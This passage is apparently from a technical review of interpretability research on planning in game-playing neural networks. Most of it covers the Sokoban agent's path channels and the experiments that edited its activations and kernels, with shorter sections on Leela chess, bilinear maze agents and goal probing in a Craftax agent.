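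Another experiment avoids both problems because the edit had to help the agent. The researchers built 200 levels, each with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent kept doing this and solved none of the levels, but it solved the great majority when it had some idle steps first. In a similar set, the number of idle steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels rose from zero for 2-square corridors to three for 14-square corridors.

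The researchers then replaced the idle steps with an edit. One version marked the target at the entrance as a square the agent would step onto on its way into the corridor. The other marked the first box with a direction that would move it out of the way. Both versions let the agent solve levels it had otherwise failed. In layer 2, marking the agent's step worked very well, while marking the box's push worked no better than random vectors. In layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans around layer 2 and updates the boxes' routes in layer 3.

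A random disturbance is unlikely to solve a puzzle that requires a particular first push. The edit seems to give the network a result it would otherwise need more time to compute. We would expect this if the network builds a path backward from the end of the corridor and then acts on it.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding a fixed multiple of a probe's weights to the FAR.AI network's activations made the agent move at random. They therefore made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α. With h for the activations and p for the probe's weights,

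h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p).

For example, let h = (2, 0), p = (1, 2) and α = 7. The probe's score h·p is 2, so it has to rise by 5. Since p·p is also 5, the formula adds p once. The new activations are (3, 2), and their score is 3 + 4 = 7. If the score had already been above 7, the edit would have changed nothing.

These edits could commit the agent to either of two equally good plans. When the edits imposed a worse plan and then stopped, the agent usually came up with a better one and followed it. So the stored plan influences the agent's moves, but the network keeps revising it. A single successful edit shows control over the next moves, but not necessarily over the rest of the level.

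### Removing the memory of the path channels

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels directly, without a probe. If these channels store the plan, the agent should play much worse when they can't carry anything over from one step to the next. At each step, the researchers erased a channel's older content and let the network recompute the channel from the previous image and the other channels. Setting the channels to zero throughout would have been too crude a test, because it would also have removed whatever the network had just computed.

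Removing the memory of all 59 path channels in this way lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent of its original value. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Part of this difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so the researchers also tested 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate fell by 41.3 percent, about four times the drop for the 37 other channels.

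This shows that the path channels carry information from step to step that the agent needs. The other channels may still be important. They include the eight next-action channels, which hold only the coming move. The network computes that move anew at every step, so removing these channels' memory has little effect. Without any memory in the path channels, the agent still kept about 42 percent of its original solve rate. In many levels it could apparently manage with what it recomputed at each step and what the other channels retained.

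### Steering with single channels

The researchers then edited channels according to their labels to change the agent's next move. They tested these edits on 10,000 steps of play and compared the results with those from edits based on probes.

| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 |
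| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 |
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 |
| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5 |
| Activations, using the agent probe | 20.7 |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning. The next-action channels pass the coming move to the network's output, so editing them is almost the same as choosing the move. The box channels are more informative. They mark where a box will go rather than the agent's next move, so an edit to them has to pass through the rest of the network before it can change that move.

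The agent channels score lower because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also counted the steps where it was pushing one. The box probe and agent probe show a similar gap.

Taufeeque and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the probes found a predictive representation but not a causal one. The difference is large for the agent's moves, where the channels scored 53.2 percent and the probes 20.7 percent. For the boxes it is small, at 86.3 against 82.5 percent, and the ranges overlap given the reported margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points. A probe that succeeds in more than four out of five cases must be picking up much of what drives the agent, even if it also puts weight on channels that are only correlated with it. The main advantage of the box channels is that a researcher who knows which channel holds a move can then examine the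 weights that feed it.

### What the edits left open about the Sokoban algorithm

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. The interventions are strong evidence that plans guide both networks' actions, because when researchers changed the stored moves, each network's behavior changed to match.

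The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues give examples in which they added a wall across a planned route and the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old one. They conjecture that the network represents some routes as complete and not needing further search. If it had evaluated all the available routes at every step, it would have switched each time. When it kept the old route, it behaved much like a network that only repairs routes when something blocks them.

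Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a choice between routes by writing two unfinished ones into its memory at the start of a level. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each lacked its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which had reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. So the network can hold two routes for one box and discard one of them, which earlier work with probes had not managed to show. But it did not choose by length, although every extra step reduces the agent's reward. The experiment used a single level and routes that the researchers supplied, so it does not show how often the network creates such a choice for itself.

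Other choices remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

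## What was read from the weights of the Sokoban network

Editing activations showed that the Sokoban agent acts on a stored plan, but not how the network produces that plan. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's kernels in *Interpreting learned search*, an early version of their paper on path channels. They describe four stages, in which the network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and targets, lengthens them, stops or removes the ones that run into obstacles, and keeps only the strongest direction at each square.

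They relied on the existing channel labels to recognize these stages in the kernels, and most stages needed further evidence from running the network.

### Choosing which kernels to read

A kernel can change a path channel only by acting through one of the layer's four gates, which the researchers call i, j, f and o. Each gate squeezes the sum of its inputs into the range from −1 to 1 (for i and o) or from 0 to 1 (for j and f). The gates update the layer's two sets of memory channels, c and h:

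c = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The path channels belong to h, which is also passed to the other layers.

To find out which gates matter, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each one with its average value and counted how many levels the agent still solved. Without i, j or o, or without h itself, it solved none. Without f, performance fell by only 2.66 percent. Replacing the old content of c at the start of each time step cost 21.28 percent. They therefore treated f and the old content of c as constants, which leaves

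h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j),

where μ is a fixed number for each channel. The agent can still remember a plan under this simplification, because the gates also receive the previous h through kernels of their own. But a loss of 21 percent is a lot to set aside, and the decision to do so rested on an activation intervention scored by the agent's success, not on the weights.

Even with one gate fewer, there were too many kernels to read one by one. For a given path channel, the researchers ranked the other channels by the largest value each added to it anywhere on the board. This ranking depends on activations as well as weights, and so partly on the levels they ran the network on.

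The product of gates in the formula also makes it risky to judge a kernel by its sign. One channel for boxes that will move down, L1H17 (channel 17 of the middle layer), marks a planned move with a negative value. It feeds L1H18, a channel for the agent moving down, through positive weights into i and o and negative weights into j. A planned move therefore makes i and o negative and j large. With i = −0.8, j = 0.9, o = −0.8 and μ = 0,

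h ≈ −0.8 × tanh(−0.72) ≈ 0.49.

The two negative gates produce a positive mark for the agent's move, although someone who read only the weights into i would have expected a negative one. These weights also can't show that L1H17 uses negative values for planned moves, which was learned from its activations.

### Starting a path from the image

Before the image reaches the gates, it passes through an encoder of two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels. Neither layer applies a nonlinear function, so both consist only of multiplication and addition, and the researchers could combine them with the gate's own 3×3 kernels into a single step:

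W = G ∗ E₂ ∗ E₁

E₁ and E₂ are the encoder's kernels, G are the kernels through which a gate receives the encoded image, and ∗ means applying one set of kernels after another and summing over the channels in between. The gate's kernel covers 3 columns of the encoded image. Those depend on 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 columns of the first encoder layer's output, which in turn depend on 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 columns of the original image. The same holds for rows, so the combined kernel is 9×9 for each of the three colors.

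Besides saving work, combining the two encoder layers gives a kernel that doesn't depend on how training happened to mix the channels between them. Those channels have no fixed meaning, because we could mix them in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the output.

The formula is exact only away from the border, because each layer separately pads its input with zeros beyond the edge. A gate's value at a square depends on a 6×6 block of the first encoder layer's output, and such a block fits inside a 10×10 level in only 5 × 5 = 25 positions. For the other squares, the combined kernel is an approximation, though perhaps a good one.

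The encoder is the only part of the network whose weights can be interpreted almost on their own. The image shows the agent in green, boxes in brown and targets in red, so the researchers can work out what a combined kernel responds to without running the network. Many of the combined kernels detect an agent or a target a few squares away in a particular direction. The kernels that feed the box-movement channels consistently activate squares ahead of a box or the agent, in the channel's direction, and squares on the near side of a target, from which a box could arrive. One of them responds only on the squares occupied by the agent and the boxes. Recognizing this as the start of a plan, though, requires knowing what the receiving channel marks, such as future pushes to the right, and the researchers got that label from the agent's moves.

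A small example with invented weights illustrates the next step. A 3×3 patch of a level has walls below it and to its right, and free floor above it and to its left so that the agent can get behind the box. Two channels mark planned pushes, one for pushes to the right and one for pushes down.

```
level                    right        down
box    floor  floor      1  0  0      1  0  0
floor  wall   floor      0  0  0      0  0  1
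wall   wall   target     0  0  0      0  0  0
```

A path starts in both directions from the box's square. Another starts on the square above the target, since pushing a box down from there would put it on the target.

### Extending the path

The kernels between path channels carry these first marks across the board. Taufeeque and colleagues describe two main types. Linear extension kernels connect channels for the same direction and extend a path straight by one square. Some work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Turn extension kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a path going right can turn downward. One turn kernel serves for both forward and backward turns. The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so the network tends to continue straight until something stops the path. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering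 a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues summarize the order as straight extension first, then turns near walls or near squares that already belong to another direction.

In the example, let a linear kernel pass on 0.8 of a value and a turn kernel 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the support that two neighboring squares give each other once both are active. After two rounds of straight extension, the channels look like this:

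```
right                 down
1    0.8  0.64        1     0    0.8
0    0    0           0.8   0    1
0    0    0           0.64  0    0.8
```

The turn kernel adds another 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the "down" channel in the top right corner, because a box pushed right from the middle of the top row would arrive there. The path from the box has now met the path from the target. A second path has run down the left side into a wall, and the path on the right has run past the target.

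The numbers also fade with distance. A value multiplied by 0.8 at each square falls to about 0.11 of its original size after ten squares. The real network has a similar problem on levels much larger than those it trained on, where a plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares.

The extension patterns are visible in the weights, but with two complications. First, the researchers' table of offsets shows that 71 of the 96 channels hold their patterns out of place, nearly all by one square up, left or both. This may be partly because the encoder uses 4×4 kernels, which have no middle square. Suppose channel A holds its pattern one square too far left and channel B holds its pattern in the right place. A kernel that copies A into B one square to the right then only corrects the displacement, but the same nine weights would extend a path if both channels were well aligned. The researchers needed activations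 and the agent's future moves to estimate the offsets, so they could not have told an extension from a correction by reading the kernel alone.

The other complication is that the kernels they display as evidence are averages over many pairs of channels. They also show individual kernels that connect one box-down channel to another, and say in the captions that many have the expected pattern but most do not. An average can show a pattern that hardly any of its members have. There is still a good argument for looking at it. If several channels A₁ to A_n carry the same pattern A, and each feeds a gate through its own kernel K, the gate receives

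K₁ ∗ A₁ + … + K_n ∗ A_n = (K₁ + … + K_n) ∗ A,

which is n times the average kernel applied to A. In that case the average describes exactly what the gate receives, and the individual kernels don't matter. But whether the channels do carry the same pattern is a fact about activations. It can't be quite true here, since short-term and long-term channels for the same direction are active at different times.

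The connection from L1H17 ("box moves down") to L1H18 ("agent moves down") is better evidence, and it involves no average. The agent has to stand on the square above a box to push it down, so if the labels are right, the kernels from L1H17 to L1H18 should shift the pattern one square up, and they do. Both channels have an estimated offset of zero, so the shift is not a correction for misplaced patterns. The labels came from activations and moves, not from this shift, so this is one of the few places where reading weights tested a label instead of depending on it.

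The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find the agent's path to a box. The researchers call all the extension kernels together a "transition model" because they encode where a box or the agent will be after a move.

### Stopping and pruning

Alone, the extension kernels would extend a path through walls and past targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found negative contributions at those squares that counteract this. They come from the encoder and the entity channels, mostly the channels that mark targets. In their example, the kernels that extend a path to the right spill over onto the squares of the box and the target, and contributions from the encoder and the target channels cancel the excess. They show this by multiplying the weights by the activations on one level. The kernels are the same on every level, but the amount of cancellation can vary.

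The encoder's kernels also remove moves from the plan once the agent has made them. Many of the kernels that feed the path channels respond to the agent or a box with the opposite sign to a planned move. When a box arrives at a square, the new image therefore weakens the activation that represents the planned move there, and the plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out. This is easier to read directly from the combined 9×9 kernels than any other aspect of how the plan changes, if one knows which sign each channel uses for a planned move.

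Walls can do more than cancel a path. In the example, suppose the target contributes −0.8 and a wall −2. The value on the target then falls from 0.8 to 0, while the value on the wall at the bottom left falls from 0.64 to −1.36. The backward extension kernel that lengthens paths also passes on negative values, again at 0.8 of their size:

- The square above the wall receives 0.8 × (−1.36) ≈ −1.09 and drops from 0.8 to −0.29.
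- The box's square receives 0.8 × (−0.29) ≈ −0.23, so its "down" value drops from 1 to 0.77.

The middle of the failed path is now gone, and the first step that led to it is weaker. The network needs no separate mechanism for giving up on a path, because the kernels that build paths also carry back the signal that a path has failed. The backward kernels carry this signal along a forward path, and the forward kernels carry it along a path built backward from a target. The researchers call this backtracking.

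*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about work at FAR.AI in February 2023, describes a similar mechanism in an earlier network that solved loop-free mazes. That network spread negative values outward from dead ends. At a junction, it continued with a negative value if all the explored branches were negative, and with a positive value if one of them was positive. The work on the Sokoban network grew out of this result.

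The main demonstration of backtracking in Sokoban uses a 20×20 level. The network builds a path backward from the target and reaches a junction where the path could go straight or turn. The path goes straight, as expected from the larger weights of the linear kernels, then turns at a wall and hits a second wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall to the junction, and the other branch becomes active and connects to the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

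They then repeated this edit on 512 levels. They looked for cases where a planned square lost more than half of its activation in one step, just after a neighboring square had been negative in the same channel. In each case they replaced the negative value with its absolute value, changing −0.8 to +0.8, for example. They counted the edit as successful if the planned square no longer lost activation. The success rate was 85.1 percent (±5.0 points) for the long-term channels and 48.9 percent (±3.3 points) for the short-term ones.

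The test measures success by an activation, whereas most interventions on this network measure it by what the agent does next. It supports the account fairly strongly in the long-term channels. In the short-term channels, about half of the planned squares lost activation anyway. The researchers explain that negative values there also serve other functions, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. That is plausible, but they did not check it by filtering out those cases.

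The edit also makes success easier by adding a positive signal that was never there. If a kernel passes on a share w of a neighbor's value, changing that value from −0.8 to +0.8 raises what the planned square receives by 1.6w, and only half of that increase comes from removing the negative signal. Setting the neighbor's value to zero would have tested only the removal. The negative value could therefore have caused the loss in fewer than 85 percent of cases.

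### How one direction wins

At the box's square in the example, the "right" channel now has a value of 1 and the "down" channel 0.77. Both are still positive, so the network has to select one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels connecting short-term channels for different directions at the same square are negative on average. Each channel reinforces itself and suppresses the others, which they call a winner-takes-all mechanism.

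Suppose each direction keeps a times its own value and loses b times its rival's:

right′ = a · right − b · down

down′ = a · down − b · right

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

right′ − down′ = (a + b)(right − down).

The gap between the two values grows whenever a + b is greater than 1. With a = b = 1, it doubles in every round. The values go from 1 and 0.77 to 0.23 and −0.23, then to 0.46 and −0.46, and then to 0.92 and −0.92, so the box will go right. In the real network, the gates keep values within a fixed range, so the larger one can't grow forever.

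If there had been no wall on the left and both directions had stayed at 1, this rule would have reduced both to zero. The trained network avoids such ties because its self-supporting weight for "down" is somewhat larger than the one for "right". In a level with two equally good routes, the activations for the two directions start out similar, and the slightly stronger one takes over within about two time steps. Someone watching the agent might notice that it prefers to go down first, but could not tell from its behavior that the preference comes from a small difference between two weights rather than from some advantage of the route.

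Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so they can store a later plan for a square that another box will cross first. The researchers also traced how the later plan takes over when one box moves right across a square before another moves down from it. Until the first box has moved, the short-term "right" channel keeps the j gate of the short-term "down" channel close to zero. The "right" channel then becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the signal from the long-term "down" channel passes through. This analysis relied on the agent's behavior as well as its weights, because the researchers averaged weights multiplied by activations over squares where the two pushes had happened in this order.

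In this stage, the researchers read the pattern of support and suppression from the weights. The pattern would have been hard to see without dividing the channels into short-term and long-term, which they did by measuring how far ahead each channel predicted the agent's moves. They also deleted some of the kernels between directions to check that the competition depends on them.

### Other networks and earlier checkpoints

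The early version of the paper examined a single network but expressed fair confidence that any DRC(3,3) network trained on Sokoban in the same way would learn the same algorithm, mainly because other research groups had trained similar networks with similar results. Similar performance is weak evidence for this claim, since different mechanisms could solve the same levels.

The version that Taufeeque and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 adds four further training runs. For these networks, the researchers labeled channels automatically instead of inspecting them by hand. A channel received a label if its activations predicted box moves in one direction well enough. The researchers then examined the kernels between the labeled channels. The labels again depended on the agents' behavior, but the researchers chose the channels without looking at the weights.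 The replication is therefore informative, because the labeling did not guarantee any particular pattern in the kernels. However, the paper is inconsistent about how many of the networks show the winner-takes-all pattern. The text says most of them do, and a figure caption says all of them do.

The researchers also went back through saved copies of the original network to see when the suppression between directions appeared. They date it to 19 million of the 2,000 million training steps, just under 1 percent of the way through. Their measure is a normalized score that compares the average weight from a direction to itself, s, with the average weight between different directions, x. Normalizing a difference in this way means dividing it by the combined size of the two weights:

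score = (s − x) / (|s| + |x|)

If s is positive and x is negative, then |s| = s and |x| = −x. The denominator becomes s − x, the same as the numerator, so the score is +1 whatever their magnitudes. For example, weights of 2 and −2 give the same score as weights of 0.01 and −0.01.

By the rule for the gap between two directions, the gap quadruples in every round in the first case, where a + b = 4, and almost disappears in the second, where a + b = 0.02. A score of +1 at 19 million steps therefore shows that the weights had the right signs by then, but not that they were strong enough to widen the gap. Plotting the two average weights separately would have been more informative.

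The early date fits what the researchers found in 2024, that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. If the competition between directions is part of what the network does with extra time, it should be in place by the time the benefit appears. It was, although many other things in the network must also have changed during those steps.

### Whether the analysis holds for every input

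Taufeeque and colleagues claim that an analysis of weights applies to all inputs. This is true of a single kernel. For example, the kernels from L1H17 to L1H18 shift a pattern up by one square on every possible level. The claim also holds for the encoder's combined kernels away from the border, but it is too strong for the planning algorithm as a whole.

Each gate adds up contributions from 64 channels and the encoded image, so the researchers can read what one kernel adds, but the outcome depends on the rest of the sum. The weights alone limit how much the other kernels can subtract, but this limit is probably too loose to guarantee that a path is extended on every possible level. Every value of h lies between −1 and 1, so a kernel can contribute at most the sum of the absolute values of its nine weights. For the guarantee to hold, an extension kernel would have to contribute more than all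 the other kernels could subtract together. Even if the other 63 kernels could subtract only 0.1 each, they could subtract 6.3 together, and the scale on which the researchers plot individual weights runs only from −2 to 2. In practice, a path gets extended because the other channels usually don't cancel the extension kernel's contribution, which is a fact about activations on the levels the network has been given.

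The description also covers only part of the network. By the researchers' list of channels, about 4 percent of the kernels that carry information between channels of h (1,092 of 24,576) lead from one box-movement channel to another. The path channels clearly matter more than the others, so this share doesn't measure importance, but it gives an idea of how many kernels could modify a path without appearing in the account. The published equations also leave out the shortcut for board-wide averages and maxima, although it could influence every square at once.

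Twenty-one channels have no label. The researchers describe them in a table as "not very useful", but write in the main text that their activations are sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels, where they act as heuristics for choosing between plans. These statements are hard to reconcile. The researchers are confident that the unlabeled channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. This argument is based on activations and behavior on ordinary levels. Establishing the claim for every input would require tracing all the routes from the unlabeled channels to the output.

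The kernels do not yet explain several of the network's behaviors. Path extension tends to head toward boxes and targets instead of spreading evenly in all possible directions, but only when the boxes and targets are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. The linear and turn kernels don't account for this, because they respond to neighboring squares and not to a distant target. The kernels also don't explain why the agent switches between boxes halfway through, or why it changes its plan after a tiny change to the level. If two levels differed by one wall, the researchers could not predict from the kernels which plan the network would choose in each.

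Reading the weights therefore yields statements about individual contributions that hold for every input, and an account of how these contributions usually combine. That account needs to be tested on inputs, like any other explanation.

### Reading the weights of the other two agents

Research on Leela and on the original maze agent has relied mainly on activations. In Leela's case, one reason is a component that most transformers don't have. A researcher could read an attention head's query and key matrices from the weights, but a further small network called smolgen takes in the activations of the whole board and adds its own number to each comparison of two squares:

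score(x, y) = (comparison of squares x and y) + smolgen(whole board, x, y)

The head's own matrices determine only the first part. Jenner and colleagues expected smolgen to make it much harder to understand how the attention patterns arise. They wanted to know what the heads do, not how they compute their patterns, so they used the combined pattern as they observed it. They did find that the first part alone is enough to read off the third move's landing square in L12H12, the head that links the third move to the first. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read this head's weights, although smolgen might matter more in other heads.

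Later work on Leela has used similar methods. Cruz analyzed activations and attention patterns. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* comes slightly closer to the weights with the logit lens, which passes activations from an intermediate layer through the network's own output weights to see which move they would produce. This uses the weights without interpreting them. In puzzles where an intermediate layer has the right move but the final output does not, the right move is still there after the last attention step 63.4 percent of the time, so much of the change happens in the feed-forward part of the final layer.

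For mazes, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, took a different approach and trained a new agent whose weights would be easier to read. In an ordinary network, a layer often sets negative values to zero, so the effect of a weight depends on which values happen to be negative for a given input. They replaced this step with the product of two weighted sums. If x is the list of input values and u and v are two lists of weights, the output is

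y = (u · x)(v · x).

This expression has an exact decomposition into squares,

y = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)²,

where one can calculate the filters f₁ and f₂ and their strengths λ₁ and λ₂ from the weights alone. The formula holds for every input to the layer. Agents of this type learned four Procgen games, including the maze game, about as well as a comparable ordinary network.

Oozeer and colleagues still needed a probe to find the filters that detect cheese. They trained it on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without cheese, then calculated which filters in the preceding layer contribute most to what the probe responds to. The strongest positive filter was most active at the cheese but also responded to other patterns, and the strongest negative filter canceled much of this other activity. As in the Sokoban work, they read the mechanism from the weights and used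 activations to label it. Here, though, the label was based on the position of the cheese in the input, so it did not depend on anything the agent did.

Their tests of whether the agent needs these filters are less convincing. When they kept only the two strongest filters for each output channel, the agent solved mazes as well as before. But a single output channel has only two filters with any strength, as the formula for y and their own plot show, so removing the others was bound to change nothing. A second test, in the last hidden layer, is more informative because many filters there contribute to each action. Keeping only the strongest one for each action was enough for a success rate near 100 percent. This suggests that a small part of that layer's weights determines where the agent goes, though Oozeer and colleagues tested the network's ability to solve mazes, not whether it would choose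 cheese over a corner.

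## What changing the weights showed

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the Sokoban network's kernels to work out how the network extends a planned path across the board. Their explanation assigns a function to particular weights, so the most direct test is to change those weights and see whether the network still performs that function.

Changing activations tests such an account less precisely. Suppose we want to know whether the "right" channel suppresses the "down" channel through the kernels that join them. Setting the "right" channel to zero would stop any suppression, but it would also erase everything else the channel contributes, including the path to the right. Deleting the kernels removes only the link between the two channels.

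For a single level, a researcher could get the same effect by subtracting the kernels' contribution at every square and every moment. But a weight edit also applies to levels nobody considered when choosing it, which gives the account more chances to be proved wrong.

Researchers still have to run the edited network to learn what the edit does, because other channels might compensate for a deleted kernel or overwhelm a strengthened one. They can check the resulting activations or moves only on the levels they test.

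### Deleting the kernels between two directions

To test the competition between directions, the researchers built a level with two equally good paths for a box. In the intact network, one path soon suppressed the other. When they set the kernels joining the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the network on the level again, both paths stayed active.

The simplified equations for the competition predict this result. Without the suppression term, b = 0, and

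right′ = a · right, down′ = a · down.

The ratio between the two values never changes, so neither direction wins.

The conference slides by Taufeeque and colleagues describe the edited network as "not able to select the plan". That description fits the box channels, but the agent may still be able to choose a move. Later in the computation, the agent-movement channels for each direction suppress the next-action channels for the other directions, which gives the network another way to select one direction. The demonstration concerns only the stored plan, and the agent's next push could still look normal.

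Deleting whole kernels also removes more than the suppression. Kernels between different directions use their weights for neighboring squares to turn a path around corners. Losing those weights probably did little harm here, because a straight path from the box and a straight path from the target can meet at a corner without a turn kernel. A more precise edit would delete only the weights that link the two directions at the same square.

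The result is good evidence that these kernels do the suppressing in this level. But it comes from one constructed level, chosen because the two paths were equally good. In an ordinary level, one path may start far enough ahead that the competition hardly matters. Deleting the same kernels and counting how many ordinary levels the agent still solves would show how much the agent relies on them.

### Playing on larger boards

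The researchers' other weight intervention was meant to fix a failure on levels much larger than the 10×10 levels used in training. The kernels work on a board of any size, but the network's output stage is built for 10×10 boards. It connects each of 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 activations to 256 units. These connections use 819,200 weights, nearly two thirds of the whole network, and there are none for the activations of an eleventh row.

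In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with a much smaller one. They used probes that predict the agent's next move from the activations at each square of the last layer. For each direction, they calculated the probes' average score over the board, the highest score and the share of squares with a positive score. They combined these using three learned weights and added a learned constant for each direction. On the levels used to fit these seven numbers, the replacement chose the same move as the original output 83 percent of the time.

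The 2025 paper reports 77.9 percent agreement for a replacement with 135 parameters. Four probes with 32 weights each, plus the seven numbers, add up to 135, so this may well be the same replacement, but the difference in accuracy remains unexplained.

With this output stage and its original kernels, the network solved about 12 percent (59 of 480) of the levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions and about 37 percent (180 of 482) of those no larger than 10 in either. Taufeeque and colleagues took the levels from an existing collection and allowed up to 1,000 steps for each. The network needed 128 idle steps before it solved one of the large levels.

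The network can solve some levels far outside its training, but designers can easily build ones it can't solve. One example is the zig-zag level, which can be enlarged by adding alleys and making them longer. The network solved zig-zag levels up to 15×15 and failed all the larger ones. It also solved the 20×20 level used to demonstrate backtracking, but not the 30×30 or 40×40 versions. Board size alone can't explain these failures, since a 16×16 zig-zag is smaller than the 20×20 level.

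Judging by the activations, this may be because the plan in the 40×40 backtracking level fades as it gets longer and never extends beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had enough time to extend it further. The researchers' picture of the faded plan comes from step 50, when each of the three layers had run 150 times, and in the 20×20 level the plan had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. Training also put little pressure on the network to learn stronger kernels, because the playable part of a training level is only 8×8.

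### Strengthening the recurrent kernels

If the plan fades because each kernel passes on too little of it, larger weights should carry it farther. The researchers multiplied by 1.2 all the kernels that carry the channels of h into the gates and left the encoder's kernels unchanged. The scaled kernels contain about 221,000 weights, or 17 percent of the network.

| Level | Original kernels | Recurrent kernels × 1.2 |
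|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | Solved up to 15×15 | Solved up to 25×25 |
| Backtracking | Solved at 20×20, failed at 30×30 and 40×40 | Solved up to 40×40 |

The earlier toy example shows why a modest change can have such a large effect. Its kernel passed on 0.8 of a value at each square. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises this share to 0.96. After ten squares, 0.66 of the value is left instead of 0.11, and after twenty, 0.44 is left instead of 0.01.

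The real network's gates make the effect uneven. This example uses the simplified formula h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j) with μ = 0, and assumes that all of each gate's input comes through the strengthened kernels. For a strong plan, with i = o = −0.8 and j = 0.9, multiplying the gates' inputs by 1.2 raises h from 0.49 to 0.58, or 17 percent. For a faint plan, with i = o = −0.2 and j = 0.6, it raises h from 0.024 to 0.035, or nearly half. The faint plan gains proportionally more in this example because the strong plan's gates are already close to their limits.

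The successes in the table came from a factor of 1.2, and a larger factor is not always better. In the toy, multiplying by 1.4 raises the share to 1.12, so the value grows with every square instead of fading. The toy's numbers are invented and don't show where the real limit lies, but the researchers found that larger factors can make the real network unreliable. At 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 backtracking level got stuck in a loop. The network could not backtrack and explore other paths, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

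One possible explanation is that strengthening the recurrent kernels upsets the balance between extending a path and stopping it. Part of the negative signal at walls comes from the encoder, whose kernels stayed the same, so a path that grows stronger at every square might overwhelm that signal. The researchers did not test this explanation.

They also tried multiplying all the network's weights by the same factor, and multiplying only some of them, such as the kernels of the path channels. Neither worked as well. Even with the successful edit, the plan faded again on much larger levels.

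### A prediction about unfamiliar levels

The explanation in terms of kernels suggested that making one group of kernels a fifth stronger would help the agent on levels outside the network's training, and the agent's performance on the edited levels did improve. Someone who had only watched the agent could have discovered that it fails zig-zag levels above a certain size, but would have had no reason to expect this repair to work.

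The prediction drew on the activations as well as the weights. The researchers first saw the plan fading in the activations, then found a possible cause and remedy in the kernels. They did not calculate the factor of 1.2 from the weights, which would have been a much more demanding test. They also did not test the original agent's full behavior, because every large level required the substitute output stage. That stage probably causes some failures itself, but it can't easily explain the improvement, because the network needed it both before and after the edit.

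The result for the path channels does not fit the account neatly. If path extension was the only thing too weak on large boards, strengthening the kernels of the path channels should have been enough. The next-action channels may also need a stronger signal, or the edit may have disturbed the balance between the path channels and the channels that stop them. Both explanations are compatible with the account, though it does not imply either.

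The successful edit was also too broad to test most of the details. It strengthened the kernels that extend paths, those that suppress rival directions and thousands with no known function. Any mechanism that passes information from square to square through these kernels, even a slow rule of thumb that never compares plans, might lose information with distance and work better when the kernels are strengthened. The repair supports the claim that a plan spreads through the recurrent kernels and fades on the way, but it provides little evidence about how the network chooses between plans.

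A broader test would be to run the strengthened network on the large levels in the 2024 collection, where the network with its original kernels failed 421 of 480. The results would show whether fading is a common cause of failure or mainly a problem in levels built to have long paths.

### Changing what a Craftax agent pursues

The Sokoban researchers started with an account of the weights and edited them to test it. A preliminary study of another agent used training to find which weights to edit. The researcher wanted to know whether an agent has a general ability to work toward goals, and whether one could find the current goal inside it and substitute another.

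The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It earns rewards for a long list of achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Many achievements depend on others. For example, the agent needs a crafting table to make a pickaxe, and it needs wood to make the table. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that takes in a series of past observations. The researcher trained it with PPO for one billion steps.

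The researcher first looked for goals in the activations. Linear probes predicted the next achievement the agent would complete, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

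In Sokoban, by contrast, probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw board, and edits based on the memory probes changed the agent's route. The accuracy of the Craftax probes is not evidence that the agent represents its goals, though it might do so in a form that linear probes miss.

The second attempt changed the weights. The researcher took copies of the trained agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a different reward. There were twelve rewards:

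- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava

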